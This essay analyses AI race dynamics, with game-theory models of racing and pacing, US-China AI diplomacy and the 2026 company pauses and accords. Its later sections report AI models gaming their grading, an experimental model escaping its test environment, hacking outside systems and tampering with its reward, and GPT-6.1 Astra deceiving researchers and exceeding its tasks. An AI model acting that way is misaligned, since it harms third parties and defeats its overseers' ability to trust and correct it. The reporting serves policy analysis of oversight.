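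A short timeline does not by itself justify hurrying. Amodei and Pachocki want the industry to slow down because they expect very capable AI soon. At Davos, Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline because it would be better for the world. Someone who wants to hurry also has to believe that getting there first would make things safer, or at least more profitable, and this belief about rivals needs its own evidence.

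A forecast of AGI in three years may also turn out wrong because people took it seriously, if it persuades governments to limit the pace of development. Giansiracusa doubts that Anthropic's warnings will have this effect, because he thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed. Anthropic has since briefly delayed a training run but has kept building.

Forecasters would do less harm if they stated their assumptions about how companies will behave. Christiano does this when he estimates the risk if development proceeds "as fast as possible" and expects a lower risk if developers are more cautious. A single date doesn't show that people can still change when AGI arrives.

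### Spreading effort across dates

Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, many people advise hedging by dividing effort among projects that suit different dates. This works best when each extra dollar given to a project does less good than the last. Suppose a project's value rises with the square root of its funding, so that a quarter of the budget produces half the value that the whole budget would. The best split between two projects then depends on the timeline, but both always get some money.

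| Chance of AGI within 3 years | Chance within 8 years | Best share for A | Best share for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 58% | 42% |
| 20% | 50% | 39% | 61% |
| 10% | 30% | 29% | 71% |

The middle row is for a funder who thinks the short and long timelines are equally likely. Even a funder who is sure of the short timeline should spend 42% of the budget on the slow project. A small funder can still specialize if others cover the remaining dates. A researcher cannot easily divide a career, but can learn skills useful on several timelines.

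Governments can hedge by testing a policy against several futures to see whether a plan that works in one would fail in another. The British Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 for this purpose. It describes five contrasting scenarios, built by combining six major uncertainties in different ways.

Neither A nor B helps if AGI arrives within three years, which has a 30% probability on the short timeline. Preparing for that case requires measures that would work within months, such as emergency plans and a duty to report how much AI research is done by AI systems. Such reports would also improve the forecasts, because the companies with the best evidence about the date can currently keep most of it secret. Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI workers, which outsiders need to know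 to estimate whether progress will accelerate or fade.

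## Whether rivalry forces the race

A laboratory that expects AGI soon might still slow down if it were sure others would too. The laboratories say that none of them can slow down alone, and American officials say that the United States cannot slow down unless China does. Axios called this the "classic prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Whether AI fits this description depends on how dangerous racing is and how much the winner gains.

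### How competition reduces safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

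A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows:

*s* = lead / *e* (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If the leader were more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake. If enmity were only 0.3, the same lead would let the leader be completely safe.

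The table applies the paper's formulas to teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 2. It gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The danger here rises with more rivals, more enmity between them, and more knowledge of where each team stands. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that has no idea where anyone stands gains little by taking slightly more risk.

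More rivals do not always increase the risk. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, enmity is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Today's laboratories are close to the last column, since they sell their models and anyone can compare them. This complicates the case for companies publishing more about their progress, because the danger in the race model comes from knowing how capable a rival is. Knowing how careful a rival is doesn't create that danger, so an outside evaluator could check a company's precautions without telling its competitors how good its next AI model will be.

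The model also assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. If a disaster could kill everyone, this assumption makes racing look more attractive than it is.

### A game with two players

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or to pace themselves. The winner gains 100 and the loser gains nothing. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one races, it wins. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both pace, 10% if one races and 20% if both race. A catastrophe costs each country *L* and leaves no prize to win. If both pace and *L* is 100, each can therefore expect

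0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 100 = 47

| A country's choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if *L* = 100 | Payoff if *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Pace | 47 | 29 |
| Race | Pace | 80 | −10 |
| Pace | Race | −10 | −100 |
| Race | Race | 20 | −160 |

When *L* is 100, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore race and get 20 each, though they could have had 47 each if both had paced. When *L* is 1,000, pacing is better, so a country should slow down even if it is certain that its rival will race.

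The prize, the rival and the chances of catastrophe are the same in both columns. The dispute over racing is therefore partly about risk, since two people can agree completely about the incentives to compete and still disagree about whether to race if one of them thinks a catastrophe would be far worse.

The two countries may also disagree with each other about *L*. If one estimates it at 100 and the other at 1,000, the first races, the second paces, and both face a 10% chance of catastrophe. The more worried country then has a selfish reason to persuade its rival that the danger is real.

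### When each side would slow down if the other did

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side wants to hold back if the other does, but wants to race if the other races.

The two-player game becomes a trust dilemma if one reckless country can create most of the danger. Suppose a lone racer raises the chance of catastrophe to 15% instead of 10%, and *L* is 500. Each country gets 39 if both pace and −60 if both race. A lone racer gets 10 and a lone pacer gets −75. Each country therefore does better to pace if its rival paces and to race if its rival races. With these numbers, a country should pace if it thinks there is at least a 34% chance that its rival will.

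A country does not need to be certain that its rival is complying with a treaty. Katzke and Futerman argue that imperfect checks could be enough when both sides have much more to lose from a race than from restraint.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) build a more general model, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find that the pressure to race is greatest when the two countries are nearly level. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, because a country that races may risk catastrophe and win nothing. They also find cases in which the leader pauses but the country behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

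One of the paper's co-authors is Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a ban, but *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the RAND Corporation, similarly found that existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. These models show that restraint can be in a country's own interest, but not whether it actually is, because the size of the risk is an assumption.

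### The argument for winning

The best argument for racing is that a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build up a lead and then "cash in" part of it for safety work when AI began to improve itself. The formula in *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports him, since a larger lead allows more safety, but the leader has to be willing to use it that way. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They add that China might attack before the United States could finish.

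Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumption behind racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence. If that is true, China and Russia would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. An AI that could defeat any army would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. Only very rapid progress would produce such an advantage, so they would probably have had little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, whoever ran the project could overpower the rest of the American government.

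This argument does not apply to the weaker claim that a country might want better AI for its economy and armed forces without expecting to dominate the world, and Katzke and Futerman do not object to a general technological lead. But anyone who makes the weaker claim has less reason to accept a large risk in order to win.

They admit that racing can look rational. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But if an agreement could cut the chance of China building it to 5%, the United States would do better to wait. The argument for racing therefore depends on the belief that nothing the United States does can change what China does.

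Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also oppose a bid for dominance, but their plan relies more on threats than on trust. They expect countries to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, first by secretly damaging its training runs and perhaps eventually by bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want countries to say clearly what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and let other countries see some of what happens inside them. They still want countries to compete by making their own chips and using AI in their economies and armies.

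The threat of sabotage may be hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either China or the United States would attack a nuclear power over a project that looked harmless, and they note that a cyberattack might not stop the project. Leaders might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it was too late. If they did take it seriously, they could start a war over a training run they had misunderstood. Mutual sabotage therefore requires much of the same information about a rival's projects as a treaty would.

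### Whether China would slow down

On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued against slowing down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as Curi and colleagues reported. If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "then nothing else matters". Taken literally, this means that no catastrophe could be worse than losing. *Racing to the Precipice* treats this as the case of maximum enmity. A few days later Trump also rejected a slowdown, because he wanted to keep America's lead.

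China first responded to the calls for pacing by dismissing them as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*. The reaction is not surprising, because Amodei had just written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. The Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. He was objecting to Amodei's view of China, and did not say whether China would accept a limit that also bound the United States.

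By the end of the month the tone had changed, and China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Xi Jinping said at a summit in Washington that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported. Judging only by their public statements, Xi takes the risk more seriously than Trump does. But leaders can easily make such statements without acting on them, and both governments want strong AI industries.

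Chinese models are probably months rather than years behind the best American ones, as Scher and colleagues' six-month estimate and Kimi K3's performance suggest. But catching up is easier than pulling ahead, because a company that is behind can learn from the leader's published research and products. Its progress would probably slow once the leader slowed down. The United States might therefore lose its lead in a short American slowdown without China gaining a large one.

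It is also unclear whether China's leaders are trying to build AGI at all. Rendall and colleagues find no obvious sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons research. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as saying that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies, which gain from policies that favour speed, have done much of the lobbying.

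Some Chinese companies do aim to build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues cite Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, who announced a plan to reach it and an investment of more than $53 billion. This is good evidence of Alibaba's aims but weaker evidence of the Chinese government's, just as Zuckerberg's plans are weak evidence of Trump's.

If China's leaders do not yet believe in superintelligence, they have less reason either to race for it or to sign a treaty against it. An American race could convince them that superintelligence is worth pursuing before anyone has convinced them that it is dangerous.

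### Export controls

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China because companies need large numbers of them to train and run the best models. Amodei wants to keep these controls because a longer lead would give democracies more room to slow down, and he also wants to seek an agreement with China on safety.

American policy has been less consistent. The government has loosened the controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States is not wholly committed to racing either. Loosening the controls is also hard to reconcile with Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

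Controls can also increase hostility, which could cancel their benefit. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader who is ahead by 0.3, with an enmity of 0.6, chooses a safety level of 0.5. If controls raised the lead to 0.4 but enmity to 0.8, the leader would still choose 0.5. Nobody can measure these quantities for real countries, but under Amodei's plan, China would have to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back. He would have to show that the extra lead outweighs the lost goodwill.

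Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to monitor shipments of AI chips, keep inventories of them and use chips that can report their location, mainly to keep them away from terrorists and rogue states. The same records would also help two rivals check that neither was hiding a large AI project.

Fear of China can also slow American companies. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable worldwide access to two of its models after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

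### The hotline

The two governments have begun to cooperate on a narrower problem. Their officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits in November. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought such steps could help stop problems from escalating.

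According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the two countries' dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the two countries have agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people.

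In November, two months after saying that China would not pause, Bessent announced that the dialogue had begun. He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of American agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into China's power grid, Beijing might think the United States had ordered the attack. American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened, which could help both sides stop it. But a government might hesitate to call, because it would have to admit that it had lost control of its AI and reveal something about what that AI could do.

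The hotline makes accidents less likely to turn into wars. But it does not limit anyone's AI development or let either country inspect the other, and it leaves the incentive to race almost unchanged.

### What one country can check about another

Like Scher and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, because satellites could see its enormous data centres. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and special features on chips could add evidence. However, finding out what happens inside a data centre is much harder than detecting it.

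| What a rival wants to know | How well it can find out today |
|---|---|
| Whether a country is building huge data centres | Fairly well, from satellite images and electricity use |
| Where its advanced chips are | Partly, from sales records; smuggled chips are harder to find |
| What those chips are computing | Poorly, without inspectors or new monitoring technology |
| How capable an unreleased model is | Poorly, since the owner can hide it and tests are imprecise |
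| Whether researchers have found a much better algorithm | Hardly at all, except through spies and whistleblowers |

A country under inspection has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but not so much that it exposes its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this tradeoff is why arms control treaties are rare. Inspection is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and a country keeps the two apart.

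AI in general fails both tests, because the same model can help a hospital and an army. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them, since its size would make it stand out and nobody would depend on it yet. This was more plausible in late 2024, when they were writing. The leading companies now use similar chips to serve customers and to run the agents that help build their next models, so an inspector could not tell from outside how much of a data centre was being used for self-improvement.

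A ban on large training runs would be easier to check than a pacing agreement, because any such run would be a violation. Under a pacing agreement, both sides would keep their data centres running, and inspectors would have to judge whether capabilities were growing too fast. They would need to test unreleased models, which are among the things companies and governments most want to keep secret.

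Inspectors also have to catch cheating in time. If one country could gain a decisive lead in three months of secret work, an inspection every six months would be of little use. Faster AI progress therefore makes good verification more valuable and harder to achieve.

Rendall and colleagues think joint research on safety might succeed even if limits on development fail. It would need less inspection than limits would, and would make whichever country came first more likely to know how to align its AI. But safer AI can make racing more tempting. In the two-player game with *L* at 1,000, both countries pace and the chance of catastrophe is 2%. If shared research halved all the risks, a country's payoff would be 45 if it raced while its rival paced, but only 39.5 if both paced. Once one of them raced, the chance of catastrophe would rise to 5% despite the research.

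## What restraint has been tried and what came of it

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down more than once without any agreement between them, although the laboratories say that none of them can slow down alone. The American government also held back models made by both companies. But every delay of known length lasted weeks, and the best models kept improving at least as fast as before.

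### What the companies held back

Anthropic's first delays came before the summer's incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on a new model, Mythos Preview, which had begun to game its grading. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks its models train on, for about a month. Staff had been producing environments faster than anyone could check them. They flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as rewarding cheating, and returned those to use only after fixing them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

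To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organizations' systems and tampered with its own reward. None of Anthropic's released models that took the same tests behaved as badly. This is the best evidence that any of the year's delays made a model safer, although Anthropic was testing its own work. The checks also missed problems. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and Mythos 5 still attacked real targets in the UK institute's July test.

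OpenAI slowed down after the Hugging Face breach. It stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let the work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that OpenAI gave no date for restarting that run. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it released Astra less than four weeks later.

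On 14 August Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). At the end of the month it disclosed that it had in fact paused some tests of hacking skills and had stopped training unreleased models on its riskier environments for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the time of the disclosure (Mills and Sabin, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The LessWrong commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* judged this pause smaller than OpenAI's.

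OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September is the clearest case of a company giving up a product it could have sold. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but it had ignored instructions in tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

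The cancellation did not delay OpenAI for long. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, and Epoch AI found the new model roughly level with Anthropic's best. Either OpenAI fixed the problem quickly or it accepted weaker evidence the second time. Outsiders could tell which if OpenAI published both models' results on the same alignment tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* attributes slower releases to stricter requirements. But a company that cancels a release can still use the model internally or build on it.

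| Company and date | What it held back | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments | About a month | Staff removed faulty environments until they had fixed them |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Astra's release on 3 September |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned training run | No end date given | Smaller runs to test its safeguards |
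| Anthropic, summer | Training in riskier environments | Several weeks | Most training had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | GPT-6.2 Astra's release in mid-November |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Training may start in January |

Anthropic's November delay differs from most of the others because it applies to a model that does not exist yet, so the company can't use that model internally in the meantime. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from the teams that build models to safety and security (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Its 14-day wait before a new model is allowed to help build the next one is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants for the industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days. If a generation of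 models takes six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days could lengthen that by a third to a half.

Some of the changes will outlast the pauses. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over its riskier training and testing, using about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Staff are expected to stop the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. These measures could do more for safety than a two-week pause because they also apply to every later model.

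Anthropic's embedded evaluators have so far done more to inform outsiders than to change the company's behavior. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, drew on the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. But under a voluntary arrangement, an evaluator who thinks a company is going too fast can only report the concern.

### Commercial and other pressures

OpenAI announced its August pause just over a week after Senator Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down, TechSpot reported. Several senior safety staff had also left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused.

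A shortage of chips may have made restraint easier. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that around the same time, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company short of chips gives up less by pausing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers.

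Competition weakened the companies' promises. Earlier in the year Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds. It reasoned that if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, the world could be "less safe", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic then paused some training anyway, but with a promise in place, its rivals would have known in advance when it would stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wants "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

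Amodei called his six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). All of that year's delays of known length were shorter than a few months. They show that a company can slow down alone, but not that it can slow down by more than its lead.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence of how investors viewed the decision, and unconfirmed rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have raised the price.

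Anthropic's spending plans are a stronger pressure in the other direction. It raised $81 billion from its share offering in November. It had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Anthropic can meet those commitments only if its revenue grows very fast, which will be difficult if its rivals have better models.

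OpenAI postponed its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Staying private spares OpenAI from daily trading in its shares, but it still has to persuade investors that it will keep up with competitors.

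### What the American government did

At the start of June, Trump signed an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly imposed no licensing requirement. Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step but wanted mandatory tests like those for aircraft.

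The government soon went much further than the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that later in June the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

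These interventions changed conduct more directly than any agreement. They show that a government can use existing powers to take a frontier model off the market quickly. But they restricted who could use the models without limiting how fast the companies trained new ones. Companies also have difficulty preparing for rules they cannot read, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

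### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four layers of control they agreed to.

| Layer | Who does it | What they do |
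|---|---|---|
| 1 | The teams that train and deploy models | Monitor capabilities and alignment, and prevent unintended hacking |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assesses whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receives reports from all the others and ensures that problems are fixed |

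The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how quickly.

Only the third layer relies on people outside the company and its board. The others depend on executives and directors to act on bad news from their own staff. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had people who saw the danger but no one who could make the executives listen. A board committee might help if warnings reached it without passing through the same executives.

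The accord may have little effect on companies that were already following many of its terms. Anthropic had promised to admit embedded evaluators more than two weeks earlier, and Meta had announced in August that its independent directors would review releases. A better test of the accord would be whether xAI and Google now admit outside auditors they would otherwise have refused, and whether those auditors can publish their findings.

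### Proposals in Congress

American legislatures have so far required disclosure rather than restraint. Amodei cites laws in California, New York and Illinois, which Anthropic supported because it wanted developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Congress has passed nothing comparable for frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December.

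All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would require before anything goes wrong.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on releases. A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so it would have to make its case first, and the government would not have to act in time to stop it.
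- The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on speed, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Requiring approval before release would not by itself slow a laboratory that kept its best model for internal research. A limit on the growth of capabilities could, but the SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it on January 1, 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028, about four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. If the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling every three months, it will grow 64-fold in those 18 months.

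### International declarations

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A company could therefore keep its promises without delaying anything. The United States and China, the two governments best placed to slow the race, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

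Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His call at least has a deadline, but he cannot enforce it. So far, the Paris Call and the UN appeal are statements of what their supporters want. The new US–China hotline is more practical, though it would only help contain an accident.

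### What kept accelerating

The delays left no visible gap in releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed about a week later. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* accused both companies of paying "lip service" to guardrails while continuing development.

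That is too harsh on the companies, since they did cancel a model and postpone training. Continued progress also doesn't prove the delays had no effect, because progress might have been even faster without them. But the pauses were too short to offset the acceleration METR found. A company working at twice the old pace makes up for a six-week pause in six weeks.

The companies also tended to act only after something had gone wrong. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely thought to work at OpenAI, welcomed the summer's pauses but suggested that "next time" the laboratories slow down before they lose control of anything. The April freeze and the November delay are the best evidence that they can do this. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the November delay, although protesters and safety groups were already criticizing Anthropic when it announced the decision.

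### What would show a real slowdown

If every company stopped for six weeks, the best score on Epoch AI's index would end up about 1.6 points below the old trend of 14 points a year, and the gap would then stay the same. If progress instead became a quarter slower, the gap would grow to 3.5 points after one year and 7 after two. It would therefore take at least several months of scores to tell a real slowdown from ordinary variation between models.

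Test scores for released models can also mislead, because a company can delay a release while its internal models keep improving. Embedded evaluators could run the same tests on the best internal model every month and publish the trend without describing the model. They could also report the share of research that AI does on its own. If that share kept rising as fast as it did at Anthropic in 2026, a slowdown would not address the danger of self-improvement.

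Computing power has to be totaled across the whole company to show whether a lab has cut back. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, most of the computing power this freed went to other models. If Astra-class training had used 100 units before, it gave up 59, and other work took about 50 of those, so total use fell by only about 9 units. Moving work away from the riskiest model may still have made OpenAI safer.

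OpenAI has begun to suggest a common measure. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) says that OpenAI would use perplexity, along with other tests, to tell when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

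Perplexity would be hard to use as the only measure, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI also has not proposed a first threshold or said what evidence would let a company pass it. Until it does, nobody can tell whether the limits would ever have stopped one of its models.

The reasons for restarting matter as much as the length of a pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. If a company published its requirements for restarting before a pause and the evidence afterward, outsiders could see whether training resumed because the model was safer or because a rival had caught up.

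Anthropic will soon have a chance to do this. Amodei has promised to extend the delay to its next model if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January. The promise would be easier to check if Anthropic told its embedded evaluators now what it has to achieve and let them announce in January whether it has done so.
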